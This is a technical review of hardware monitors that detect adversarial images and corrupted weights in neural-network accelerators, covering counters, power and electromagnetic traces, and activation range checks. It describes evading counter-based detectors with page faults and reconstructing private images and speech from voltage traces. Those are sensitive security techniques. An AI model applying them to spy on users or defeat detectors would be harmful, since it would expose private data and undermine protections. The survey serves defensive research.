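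Some of these quantities probably contribute much more than others. On a dense accelerator, the zeros and the activation ranges vary with the image, but the number of multiply-add operations doesn't. SAMURAI is therefore closer to a monitor of the network's activations than to AdvHunter, even though both papers use the word "counter".

The researchers collected the counter values through software hooks, pieces of code that copy a layer's results while the network runs. The experiments can therefore show that the chosen statistics carry information about an attack, but the researchers did not test a finished circuit on a chip. An edge accelerator that rounds activations to 8 bits would produce slightly different statistics, and the rounding could erase a small change caused by an attack.

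The choice of attack is a bigger limitation. TANTO was trained and tested on DeepFool images, which often leave the network unsure of its answer. TANTO may have learned to recognise that uncertainty, which a Carlini–Wagner image built to produce a confident wrong answer would not show. Testing on an attack left out of training would show whether TANTO had learned something more general.

The researchers also give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so we can't tell from the 98% figure how often SAMURAI would interrupt normal use. Sateesan and Dushku's circuit also uses activation statistics, but it was trained only on ordinary images. It flagged 16% of PGD images at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and attacks differed, but the gap raises the question of how much of SAMURAI's accuracy depends on having been trained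 on the attack it is detecting.

### Why processor counters are unreliable evidence

Engineers originally added performance counters to processors to help find bugs and slow code. In 2019, Das, Werner and colleagues reviewed the use of these counters in security and found several problems that also affect the detection of adversarial inputs (*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*).

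Processors have few counter registers. A modern Intel core can record hundreds of types of event, but it has only three fixed counters and four programmable ones. In *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018) read counters while a network classified handwritten digits. They report that Linux's measuring tool can usually record at most six to eight events at once. A monitor that needs more has to repeat the inference or switch the registers between events, and switching leaves gaps in the record.

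The counters also record everything else that runs on the core. To measure one program correctly, the operating system has to save its counts each time it switches to another program and restore them when it switches back. Das and colleagues tested how skipping this step affects a malware detector. One malware sample was involved in 11,735 switches in a minute, and they estimated that about 15% of its records were contaminated or incomplete. Saving and restoring the counts raised the detector's score for another malware family from 0.62 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

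The same program can give different counts from one run to the next. *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (Weaver, Terpstra and Moore, 2021) reports such variation on common desktop and server processors, even under strictly controlled conditions. According to the University of Maine's *Deterministic Performance Counter Work*, one cause is that interrupts, which usually arrive unpredictably, add to the count of completed instructions. Some errors are much larger. In one of Das and colleagues' tests, a repeated instruction wrote to memory a million times, but the counter recorded only 253 instructions.

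Das and colleagues warn that variation of 1% to 5% can harm a security detector. Only four of the 41 security papers they reviewed acknowledged the problem, and none corrected for it.

Variation of a few per cent between runs can hide an adversarial image's effect on a count. Suppose the image raises the count by 1%, the size of the changes in the 2020 study, and repeated runs of the same image vary with a standard deviation of 2%. If the noise follows a bell curve and the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate, a single reading detects only 3.4% of adversarial images. Averaging 16 runs raises the detection rate to 37%, and averaging 64 raises it to 95%. A camera that processes 30 frames per second is unlikely to have time to run each frame 64 times.

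That calculation also assumes that all ordinary images with the same answer have the same true count. In practice they differ, and the variance of an average over *n* runs is

*σ*² = *σ*²(images) + *σ*²(runs) / *n*

Averaging reduces only the second term. If the counts for ordinary dog images differ by 2%, the detection rate in this example stays at or below 3.4% no matter how many times the monitor repeats the measurement.

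An attacker may also be able to manipulate the counts. Das and colleagues evaded a detector of software attacks by triggering page faults, in which the processor pauses to make a section of memory available. Each fault added one to the instruction count, so the attack no longer matched the detector's pattern. This might also work for an attacker who can run another program on the device, but not for one who can only put a sticker on a road sign.

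### What later work changed

In *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?*, Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined a related use of counters, detecting programs that spy on others through a shared cache. They built a detector that matched the good results in the literature, then hid an attack inside a modified harmless program. The attack still worked but caused no statistically significant change in the counters. They concluded that this kind of detection was not ready for real use. The experiment shows how a detector can do well against published attacks and fail when the attacker tries to hide, although it did not involve adversarial images.

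Researchers are still developing both kinds of counter. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the processor counters and adds a cryptographic proof that a count fell within its normal range. The proof lets a remote owner trust the reported result, but it can't make the count better at separating attacks from ordinary images. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* (Rahaman, Paria and colleagues) favours AI performance counters as a low-overhead way to monitor edge devices.

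Counters inside the accelerator would avoid several of the problems that Das and colleagues describe. Designers can include as many registers as the monitor needs, and other programs on the host don't add to the counts. An accelerator that uses integer arithmetic on a fixed schedule should also produce the same number of zeros each time it processes the same image with the same weights. That would remove variation between runs, but counts would still vary among ordinary images, and the monitor would miss an adversarial image whose counts fall within that range.

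## Can power draw and electromagnetic emissions reveal one?

Power draw and electromagnetic emissions have revealed many adversarial inputs in laboratory tests, but the best published result is hard to interpret. It comes from *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), a method that missed 40 attacks in 318,400 tests and raised no false alarms. Yet the formula printed in the paper would flag most harmless inputs, so either the calculation or the test data must have differed from the paper's description.

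These methods measure much faster than the board utilities in the previous section. Bouhlal and Brust, whose readings did no better than chance, sampled power every 10 milliseconds. AdvScan's external converter takes 1.05 million readings in that time.

### Why power depends on the data

A digital circuit draws a burst of current whenever its wires switch between 0 and 1. *NNReArch* (2022) gives the average size of this current as

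*I* = *C* × *V* × *f* × *D* / 2

where *C* is the capacitance of the active wiring (how much charge it takes to change its voltage), *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency and *D* is the rate at which the wires switch. *D* depends on both the operation and the data. For example, if an 8-bit register holding 0 changes to +1, one bit flips. If it changes to −1, which the chip stores as 11111111, all eight bits flip.

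A dense accelerator can therefore draw slightly different current for two images that give identical operation counts.

A monitor can detect attacks by comparing inputs that the network classifies the same way, as AdvHunter does, but using power traces instead of counts. This works only if an altered image of a cat that the network classifies as a dog makes the circuit switch differently than an unaltered image of a dog does, and if the difference is larger than the noise.

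### How to measure it

The simplest instrument is a shunt resistor, a small resistor in the chip's supply line. The voltage across it is proportional to the current, so with a 10-ohm resistor, a 0.1-milliamp change in current changes the voltage by 1 millivolt. An analogue-to-digital converter turns this voltage into a series of numbers. The engineer has to interrupt the supply line to fit the resistor, and the reading includes the current drawn by everything else on that line.

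An electromagnetic probe is usually a small coil that sits near the chip, without electrical contact, and picks up the changing field around the current. The reading depends on the probe's position, so moving the probe by a few millimetres may make a new baseline necessary.

Designers can also build a voltage sensor into the chip. Circuits on a chip share its supply wiring, and Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2023), in *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*, model the voltage drop in that wiring as

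*V*(drop) = *I* × *R* + *L* × d*I*/d*t*

where *R* and *L* are the wiring's resistance and inductance. A sudden rise in the accelerator's current therefore lowers the voltage briefly for its neighbours too.

A time-to-digital converter measures this drop using ordinary digital parts. It sends a clock edge down a chain of identical delay elements and records how far the edge has travelled after a fixed time. Lower voltage slows the elements, so if the edge normally passes 32 of 64, a reading of 30 indicates a voltage dip. Engineers first adjust the starting delay so that the edge stops near the middle of the chain, where the sensor can register both rises and falls (Meyers, 2026, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, doctoral thesis, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology).

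### AdvScan step by step

Paul and Zuzak designed AdvScan for someone who has a licensed neural network running on a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory. The customer can't read the network's weights or activations, but owns the board and can add a shunt resistor. Calibration requires only ordinary inputs:

1. For each possible answer, run about 100 ordinary inputs and record the chip's power draw during the network's last layer.
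2. Pass each trace through a band-pass filter, which keeps only frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz.
3. Pick one filtered trace at random as the template for that answer.
4. Compute the correlation between the template and each of the other traces. With 101 traces, this gives 100 similarity values.

The correlation between a trace *a* and a template *b* is

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²)

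where *ā* and *b̄* are the averages of the two traces. It equals 1 when the traces have the same shape and is near 0 when they are unrelated.

For each new input, the monitor records one trace, filters it and correlates it with the template for the network's answer. A t-test compares this correlation with the stored values and produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the input were ordinary. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001.

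The filter is there because single raw traces are noisy. In an early test, Paul and Zuzak could hardly tell ordinary traces from adversarial ones until they averaged 150 of each. A monitor can't rely on averaging, because an attacker may submit an altered image only once. Paul and Zuzak chose the last layer after measuring each layer's response to a PGD image in two image networks, because it gave the lowest p-value in both.

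### What the tests found

Paul and Zuzak tested two microcontrollers, an STM32F303RC and an STM32L562RE, on three benchmark tasks: classifying handwritten digits, small colour photographs and spoken keywords. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and three versions of Carlini–Wagner. For FGSM and PGD, they varied the largest permitted change to the input from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01.

Each chip processed 159,200 inputs, some ordinary and some adversarial. AdvScan missed 26 adversarial inputs on the first chip and 14 on the second, and flagged no ordinary inputs on either. Its accuracy across both chips was 99.987%. Paul and Zuzak don't state how many inputs were adversarial, so the detection rate is uncertain. If half were, the rate would be about 99.97%.

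They also examined why the method might work, using 100 images from each attack in which a handwritten 0 was misclassified as a 6. These images produced unusual last-layer activations and power traces. However, the activation score measured the distance from ordinary 0s, so a genuine 6 would also have scored high. The power score was a fairer test because it compared the altered images with the template for 6.

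### The t-test would flag most harmless inputs

Let *m* and *s* be the average and standard deviation of the *n* stored similarity values, and let *v* be the similarity of the new trace. The one-sample t-test printed in the paper is

*t* = (*m* − *v*) / (*s* / √*n*)

With 100 stored values, √*n* is 10, so *t* is ten times the distance between *v* and the average, measured in standard deviations. The denominator, *s*/√*n*, is the uncertainty in the average of 100 values, which is much smaller than the variation between individual values. A harmless input one standard deviation from the average would therefore have a *t* of 10, well above the threshold of about 4.66.

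The right tool for judging one new value is a prediction test:

*t* = (*m* − *v*) / (*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*))

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new value's own variation, and 1/*n* for the uncertainty in the average. If similarities follow a bell curve, the two tests behave very differently:

| | One-sample test as printed | Prediction test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average that triggers a flag | 0.47 standard deviations | 4.68 standard deviations |
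| Share of fresh harmless inputs flagged | About 64% | 0.001% |

Paul and Zuzak report no false positives and typically high p-values for harmless inputs. But with the formula as printed and 100 stored values, half of all new harmless inputs would have p-values below about one in a billion. So the reported results can't have come from that formula unless the harmless test inputs were far more alike than the calibration inputs.

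A likely explanation is that they used a different value of *n*. Elsewhere in the paper they write *n* = 1 for the single measurement taken at run time. If they put 1 into the formula and took *s* from the stored values, the result would be almost identical to the prediction test. But they don't show that calculation, and in one place they swap the conditions for accepting and rejecting the null hypothesis. Their code or raw similarity values would show whether they used *n* = 1.

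Even with the prediction test, the threshold relies on an assumption about very rare values. Paul and Zuzak checked 100 similarities per class and found no significant departure from a bell curve, but a sample of that size can't show how often harmless inputs land nearly five standard deviations from the average. A large test set of harmless inputs would be better evidence. If 100,000 independent inputs produced no false alarms, the false alarm rate would be below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

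### Did the harmless inputs include ordinary mistakes?

Networks also misclassify inputs that no one has altered, and these errors pose much the same problem for a monitor like AdvScan as adversarial inputs do. If the network labels an image of a cat as a dog, the monitor compares the cat's power trace with the template for dogs, whether an attacker altered the image or the cat just looks unusual.

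Paul and Zuzak don't say whether their harmless test inputs included such mistakes. When they gradually weakened an attack, AdvScan kept flagging the input until the network answered correctly again. This suggests that AdvScan responds to whatever accompanies a wrong answer, so it might also flag harmless inputs that the network gets wrong.

If a network gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong and AdvScan flags every mistake, its false-positive rate will be at least 10%. An operator might welcome those flags, since the answers are wrong, but they wouldn't be evidence of an attack. Zero false positives would then mean that the test left out ordinary mistakes. If the test included them, the result is more impressive, because AdvScan can distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes.

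### How can a slow converter capture a fast signal?

A converter normally has to take more than 52.5 million readings per second to capture a 26.25 MHz signal without ambiguity. AdvScan's external converter takes 105 million. Paul and Zuzak also describe a version that uses the microcontrollers' built-in converters, which take 5.14 million and 5.33 million.

At those speeds the signal shows up at the wrong frequency, just as a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. This effect is called aliasing. A 26.25 MHz signal would appear at about 0.55 MHz on one chip and 0.40 MHz on the other, mixed with any real activity at those frequencies. A digital filter centred on 26.25 MHz can't work on such readings.

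Engineers sometimes use aliasing deliberately, by filtering the signal before it reaches the converter and then looking for it at the lower frequency. This requires a converter whose input circuit can follow the fast signal. Paul and Zuzak don't mention aliasing or describe such a filter, and they don't report detection results separately for the two kinds of converter. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the built-in version works.

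The peak's frequency, 26.25 MHz, is exactly a quarter of the external converter's sampling rate. The peak could come from the microcontroller if the converter took four readings in each cycle of the microcontroller's clock, but converters can also produce artefacts at simple fractions of their own sampling rate. Paul and Zuzak attribute the peak to the microcontroller because it appeared in every trace, but a converter artefact would also appear in every trace. Repeating the measurement at a different sampling rate would help to distinguish the two explanations.

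The filter also removes nearly all of the trace. A recording of 5,000 readings lasts about 48 microseconds, and in that time a band only 20 kHz wide can carry little more than a single sine wave. Correlation doesn't depend on a wave's strength, so the similarity value depends mostly on when the wave peaks. Shifting one of two such waves by two nanoseconds would lower their correlation from 1 to about 0.95.

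Small errors in aligning the traces could therefore matter as much as the data. In the experiments, trigger signals marked the start and end of the last layer, but a customer with a sealed program may have no such signals. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the layer by matching patterns in a longer trace, but they did not test this.

AdvScan must also be recalibrated for each combination of device and model, and again as the hardware ages. It can't distinguish whether an unusual trace comes from an attack, a failing component or an altered model. The same researchers' earlier method, MichScan, targets altered models.

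### Earlier work with probes and on-chip sensors

*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to use electromagnetic emissions to detect adversarial inputs. The researchers recorded emissions from a commonly used FPGA accelerator, from AMD's Xilinx line, while it classified pictures of clothing. The detector's only inputs were the emissions and the network's predicted class, and it was trained only on ordinary images.

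The detector uses a set of neural networks to learn which emission patterns go with which kind of image. A separate anomaly detector for each answer then checks whether a new trace fits that answer's patterns. Together, they detected over 90% of the images from each of five attacks, with a false-positive rate below 10%. Ding and colleagues also tested a larger network on colour photographs.

A false-positive rate near 10% would be too high for most continuous uses, because a camera running at 30 frames per second would trigger about three false flags every second. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots also produced similar emission patterns, as did shirts, coats and pullovers. An attacker who makes a sneaker pass for a boot may therefore be harder to catch than one who makes it pass for a shirt.

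According to Yan and colleagues, users of the method have to divide each trace into layers by hand and train a separate classifier for each layer. Their design, UniGuard, uses a single neural network to analyse the whole trace. They placed a time-to-digital converter beside an NVDLA accelerator on an FPGA and recorded traces from 400 randomly generated networks for reading handwritten digits. They trained the detector to classify traces as ordinary inputs, adversarial inputs, backdoor triggers or attempts to copy the model.

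UniGuard labelled 97.4% of ordinary traces correctly, but only 68.6% of adversarial ones. It mislabelled many of the remaining adversarial traces as copying attempts, which can use similar altered images. When Yan and colleagues merged the two groups, accuracy on them rose to 92.1%, and overall accuracy reached 94.0%. Merging is reasonable if the device only needs to raise an alarm, because either label would trigger it.

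Two other results suggest that UniGuard would be hard to deploy widely. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% on adversarial and copying methods left out of training. When Yan and colleagues moved the sensor to other parts of the chip, overall accuracy fell to 41–48%. Adding training traces from the new positions raised it to 70–91%, so a manufacturer might have to collect attack traces again for each chip layout.

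The attacks were also easier to detect than many real ones would be, because FGSM could change each pixel by up to half the brightness range, about 16 times the limit in Sateesan and Dushku's test.

### Combining physical signals with activations

An undated preprint by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, *SentinelAI*, proposes checking the network's internal values and its physical emissions together. One part summarises the activations and the output's confidence. Another measures power, electromagnetic emissions and running time, then calculates how far they are from the usual readings for the network's answer. A third part weighs the two scores to determine whether to flag the input.

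The preprint reports tests on eight edge devices with six kinds of attack:

| Signals used | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signals only | 78.1% | 4.1% |
| Activations and output only | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| Both, with the full design | 97.4% | 1.6% |

If these figures are right, activations are more informative than physical signals, and combining the two works better than either alone. One of several reasons to doubt them is that the design samples power only 1,000 times per second. The example network takes 12.4 milliseconds on a phone chip, so the monitor would get about 12 power readings per inference. That is closer to Bouhlal and Brust's unsuccessful measurements than to AdvScan's.

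The preprint also contains careless errors. Sato and colleagues claim a 19.3-point advantage over physical signals at the same false-positive rate, but the rates in their results are 1.6% and 4.1%. They describe their work as the first to use physical side channels to detect attacks on AI, but EMShepherd had already done this in 2023. The acknowledgements contain a placeholder where the funding sources should be named. Without independent measurements, the preprint adds little support for power monitoring.

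### The same sensor can expose private inputs

A power trace detailed enough to identify an attack may also let someone reconstruct a private image. Meyers et al. demonstrated both uses of on-chip voltage sensors in FPGA accelerators.

One defence used a voltage monitor to try to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The monitor recorded the voltage while a network processed ordinary images, then flagged later traces that crossed a threshold. For a network trained on handwritten digits, at a false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged all images of random noise, 87% of greyscale photographs and 69% of clothing pictures. It flagged only 33% of digits that were rotated, inverted, or covered with lines or noise.

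These experiments didn't include adversarial inputs, but the low detection rate for altered digits, the closest comparison, suggests that small adversarial changes would also be hard to detect. The network was an especially hard case because its weights and activations were all single bits, which produced little switching. Each unusual image in the tests also followed an ordinary one. The accelerator doesn't clear its internal values between images, so its power draw depends partly on the previous input. Later frames in a long run of altered ones might produce different power readings from the first. The thesis also uses the sensors to detect hardware faults, which a later section covers.

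Meyers and his co-authors trained a neural network to turn voltage traces back into the images that the accelerator was processing. They collected the training traces on one board and attacked another board of the same type. A digit classifier recognised 96.4% of the reconstructed images correctly, compared with 98.7% of the originals.

The attack still worked at 0°C and 70°C. When the victim's network had the same structure but different weights, recognition fell only to about 93%. Recognition was lower for clothing pictures, at most 65% compared with 88% for the originals. On a larger type of board, recognition of digits was about 55% when the attacker had trained on a different board.

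The researchers later reconstructed speech spectrograms, which record how strong each pitch is over time, from accelerators that recognised 35 spoken keywords. A classifier recognised 81.0% of the words reconstructed from one voltage trace each, compared with 92.2% of the originals. When the researchers left five words at a time out of the attacker's training, recognition averaged 74% across all 35.

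Better sensors help both attackers and defenders. Meyers's speech attack used routing delay sensors, which time a clock edge through many ordinary wires instead of a fixed chain. In a comparison on part of the speech accelerator, recognition was 70.5% with these sensors and 60.0% with time-to-digital converters. The out-of-distribution monitor also used routing delay sensors.

Other researchers have recovered a network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs, using an attack called BarraCUDA (described in Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2025). *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) concerns attacks that target users' prompts and the text that language models produce on edge devices. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (October 2026) concerns attempts to determine whether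 a particular record was in a model's training data.

A monitor adds the most risk when it gives an attacker readings they couldn't otherwise get. Someone holding the device can attach their own resistor or probe, so a built-in sensor may make little difference to them. But an intruder with only remote access could gain a new way to spy on the camera or microphone if software can read the sensor. Designers can limit this risk by keeping the readings inside the monitor's circuit and sending out only an alarm.

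Some of the proposed monitors send readings elsewhere. AdvScan's external version sends a 10,000-byte trace of each inference to a companion board over an ordinary serial link, and anyone who can read that link gets the trace. Encrypting the trace would help, as would filtering it before transmission, since AdvScan's narrow filter removes most of the information.

Designers could also make the accelerator leak less. Meyers trained networks to produce weaker power signals with little loss of accuracy, which made image reconstruction less successful, though still possible. This protection may also make attacks harder to detect, because the variations that expose a private image can be the same ones that a power monitor needs.

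## Can a monitor check the network's own activations?

A monitor that checks activations can catch weight changes that ruin the network's answers, but simple checks miss most adversarial inputs when false positives must stay near 1%. Event counts and power traces give only noisy, indirect evidence of what a network computes. A circuit that reads the activations avoids most of that noise, but its designers still have to decide which activations to read and what counts as abnormal.

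### Early designs ran extra networks

The first hardware designs ran additional neural networks beside the main one. Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2017), in *DeepFense*, called these networks defenders. Each is a copy of the main network, retrained so that the activations in one chosen layer gather around a separate centre for each answer. If the main network answers *c*, the defender measures the distance

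*d* = ‖*f*(*x*) − *C*(*c*)‖

where *f*(*x*) is the list of activations in that layer and *C*(*c*) is the centre for the answer *c*. It flags the image if *d* is larger than almost all the distances measured on ordinary images. Another type of defender checks the picture itself. It tries to rebuild the image from small patches typical of the answer, and flags the image if the result is a poor match.

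DeepFense then combines the flags. If *P*ₙ is the estimated chance that a flag from defender *n* is genuine, the probability of an attack is

*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *P*ₙ)

taken over the defenders that raised a flag. Two flags with *P*ₙ = 0.4 give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.5.

Rouhani and colleagues tested the design on handwritten digits against an attacker who used the Carlini–Wagner method and knew about the defenders. One defender stopped 43% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of ordinary images. Sixteen defenders at a more sensitive setting stopped 84% but flagged 27.6% of ordinary images, since each defender adds another chance of a false flag.

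Each defender also needs roughly as much arithmetic as the main network. On the FPGAs that Rouhani and colleagues used, the main bottlenecks were fast on-chip memory and multipliers. The larger FPGA could run eight defenders on pictures of house numbers at 1,400 images per second, while an embedded Arm processor could run only one at that speed.

A detector network can run on a second accelerator, which takes up chip area, or take turns with the main network on one accelerator, which takes time. In the 2020 conference paper *DNNGuard*, Wang, Hou and colleagues proposed dividing one accelerator between the two networks so that both run at once. They based the design on the NVDLA accelerator and added a processor core to the same chip for operations that the accelerator can't perform. According to online reading notes on the paper, switches assign each arithmetic unit to one network or the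 other, and the networks share on-chip memory so that the detector can read the main network's activations without copying them. The design ran 1.42 times as fast, on average, as a pair of NVDLAs, one large and one small, with the same total resources. How many attacks the chip catches depends on the detector network that its owner loads.

*GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) reduces computation by sharing it between detection and the main network's inference. It builds on feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the network's answer changes. Running a large network several times per image is slow, so GERALT uses three small networks for detection. The main network then reuses the activations that a small network has already computed and skips its own early layers. The chip needs an extra buffer to hold those activations.

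The best connection between the networks gave 94.7% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 93.6% for the original classifier. GERALT ran about three times as fast as the accelerators it was compared with and detected 94.8% of DeepFool images. Chen and Ray do not report a false-positive rate.

### Ptolemy: following the path to an answer

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) examines how the main network reached its answer, without using a second network. Its most accurate method starts at the last layer with the unit for the chosen answer and finds the smallest set of inputs that supplies at least half of that unit's sum. If the inputs contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a sum of 10, the first two are enough. The method then does the same for each selected unit, layer by layer, back to the image. The selected units form the image's activation path, which the chip stores as a list of bits.

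Before the device is used, engineers combine the paths of many correctly classified images into one class path for each answer. At run time the monitor computes the similarity

*S* = |*P*(*x*) AND *P*(*c*)| / |*P*(*x*)|

where *P*(*x*) is the new image's path, *P*(*c*) is the class path for the network's answer, and the bars mean the number of 1s. If an image's path contains 1,000 units and 600 of them are in the class path, *S* is 0.6. A small trained classifier then uses the similarity to judge whether the image is adversarial.

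The method depends on different classes having different paths. The paths overlapped by 36% on average in a sample of ten classes from ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 classes. The overlap was 61% in CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, several of them animals.

The backward method reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.94 across five attacks on AlexNet, an eight-layer network. But it made inference take 12.3 times as long on AlexNet and 195 times as long on the 18-layer ResNet18. A faster version marks large activations as soon as each layer finishes, while the accelerator works on the next layer. It added 2.1% to AlexNet's running time, but ResNet18 still took 2.1 times as long. The chip needs a comparator in each multiplier unit, sorting circuits and 96 KB of extra memory. Gan and colleagues obtained these figures from a circuit design and a simulator, without making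 a chip.

### From paths to ranges

Checking only whether each activation lies within its usual range takes much less computation. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) recorded the values that units inside a network produced during training and stored each unit's range. Together the ranges form a box, and the monitor warns when an input produces values outside it.

The check on a network's activations was designed in software to recognise inputs unlike those in the training data. The network's confidence score is a poor way to detect such inputs, because the network isn't trained to give them lower scores.

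A range check needs only two comparisons per unit, but a network can have many thousands of units. TERMon, the monitor by Sateesan and Dushku that earlier sections introduced, applies the same idea to eight summary numbers:

| Where the monitor reads it | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Input image | Average pixel value |
| Input image | Standard deviation of the pixel values |
| First layer | Average activation |
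| First layer | Share of activations that are zero |
| First fully connected layer, near the end | Largest activation |
| Output | Probability of the chosen answer |
| Output | Lead of that answer over the runner-up |
| Output | Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread |

### How TERMon sets its ranges

Sateesan and Dushku start from a false-positive budget *α* of 1% and divide it equally among the eight measurements. Each measurement then splits its share between values that are too low and values that are too high:

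0.01 / (2 × 8) = 0.000625, or 0.0625%

For each answer, the limits are set so that only 0.0625% of ordinary inferences fall below the lower limit and only 0.0625% exceed the upper one. The monitor would flag at most about 1% of the images used to set the limits, and fewer if some images broke more than one limit.

These limits depend on very few images. Sateesan and Dushku used 50,000 images with ten possible answers, or about 5,000 per answer, so only about three images lie beyond each limit. The ranges still fit new data well, and the monitor flagged only 1.03% of 8,000 test images.

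As with AdvHunter's counts, each possible answer has its own ranges. An inference passes only if all eight measurements are within the ranges for the network's answer.

### An example with one measurement and two answers

TERMon turns the measurements into a row of bits that it can compare with the patterns for all the answers at once, rather than checking each range separately.

Suppose the monitor reads only the largest activation, in whole numbers, and the network can answer only "cat" or "dog". The normal range is 3 to 8 for cats and 5 to 12 for dogs. The circuit stores the thresholds 2 and 8 for cats, and 4 and 12 for dogs. Each lower threshold is one less than the bottom of its range because the circuit tests whether a value is greater than the threshold, and "greater than 2" means "at least 3".

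The thresholds, in order, are 2, 4, 8 and 12. For each one, the circuit writes 1 if the measurement is greater and 0 if it isn't. A measurement of 6 gives 1100. Engineers call this a thermometer code because the 1s fill up from one end as the value rises, like the liquid in a thermometer.

Each answer then needs one pattern, in which an asterisk marks a bit that doesn't matter:

- **Cat:** 1\*00. The value must be above 2 and must not be above 8 or 12.
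- **Dog:** 11\*0. The value must be above 2 and 4 and must not be above 12.

| Largest activation | Code | Fits "cat"? | Fits "dog"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0000 | No | No |
| 4 | 1000 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 1100 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 1110 | No | Yes |
| 13 | 1111 | No | No |

If the network outputs "cat" and the largest activation is 10, the monitor flags the inference. It would not flag the same value for "dog".

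Ordinary registers can't store an asterisk, so the circuit keeps two rows of bits for each answer. The value row *V* holds the required bits, and the mask *M* has a 1 wherever the bit matters. The code *F* fits the pattern if

(*F* XOR *V*) AND *M* = 0

XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and AND discards the differences that don't matter. For cats, *V* is 1000 and *M* is 1011. A measurement of 10 has the code 1110. XOR with *V* gives 0110, and AND with *M* leaves 0010. One relevant bit is wrong, so the code doesn't fit the pattern for cats.

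The full design handles ten possible answers, so it uses 20 thresholds per measurement. Its eight measurements produce a 160-bit code, which the circuit compares with ten patterns at once. The circuit needs only comparators, registers and simple logic, and takes up about 7% of the logic cells on a small FPGA.

TERMon then applies its two-of-three rule. If it flags each inference independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of three raises an alarm is

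3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

Designers can choose a stricter rule. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six would cause one false alarm in about 9.2 million healthy inferences. The rule would still have a 93.6% chance of catching, within twelve inferences, the least detectable harmful weight change in their tests.

### Why harmful weight changes stand out

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 84.0% accuracy. They flipped random bits in its 32-bit floating-point weights, adding flips until they reached 500, and ran the whole test three times with different random bits. Each cell below shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, and the share of inferences flagged.

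| Bits flipped | First sequence | Second sequence | Third sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0 / 1.0% | 72.7 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6 / 66.6% | 72.7 / 100% | −0.1 / 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6 / 66.5% | 72.7 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6 / 66.6% | 73.3 / 100% | 0.0 / 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8 / 81.4% | 73.3 / 100% | 73.7 / 100% |

The number of flips predicts the damage poorly. Ten or fewer flips wrecked the network in the second sequence, while 200 did no damage in the third. The monitor flagged 66.5–100% of inferences by the ten harmful versions of the network and about 1% of those by the eight harmless versions, the same rate as for an intact network.

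Such faults are easy to see because a weight made enormous by a flipped exponent bit pushes the activations that depend on it far beyond their usual range. The monitor hardly needs separate ranges for each answer to catch them. When Sateesan and Dushku replaced the ten sets of ranges with one set for all answers, the monitor still flagged an average of 88.1% of inferences by the harmful versions.

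A monitor that ignores harmless changes is useful where repairs are disruptive. Sateesan and Dushku give the example of a satellite, which would lose time if it stopped to reload its model after every flipped bit. Checking a signature of the weights, which the next section covers, detects harmless changes too.

The 18 test cases provide less evidence than 18 independent ones would, because each version in a sequence keeps the flips from earlier versions. In the first sequence, for example, the versions with 50, 100 and 200 flips all lost exactly 49.6 points, probably because of the same bit. The ten harmful versions show only five distinct levels of damage.

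Sateesan and Dushku repeated the test with 8-bit floating-point weights. Five of the 18 versions lost 73.8 points, and the monitor flagged every inference they made. In all five, a flip had turned a weight into "not a number", a special code for an invalid result. A circuit that checked only for that code could have detected all five without using any ranges.

One of those results also looks odd. Accuracy in one sequence had collapsed after 100 flips, was back to normal after 200 and had collapsed again after 500. If the flips accumulated as described, one of the second hundred would have had to hit the same invalid weight out of about 600,000, a chance of roughly one in 6,000. Sateesan and Dushku may therefore have generated these versions differently.

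### Why most altered and unfamiliar inputs pass

The same ranges missed most altered and unfamiliar inputs, as described in the first section. However, using separate ranges for each answer raised the share of successful PGD images that TERMon flagged from 4.1%, with a single set of ranges, to 16.1%.

An attack changes the network's answer, so TERMon compares the altered image with the ranges for the wrong answer. Some altered images fall outside those ranges, but FGSM images usually fell within them. One possible reason is that PGD keeps altering the image after the answer has changed, which may take some measurements beyond the values that ordinary images produce.

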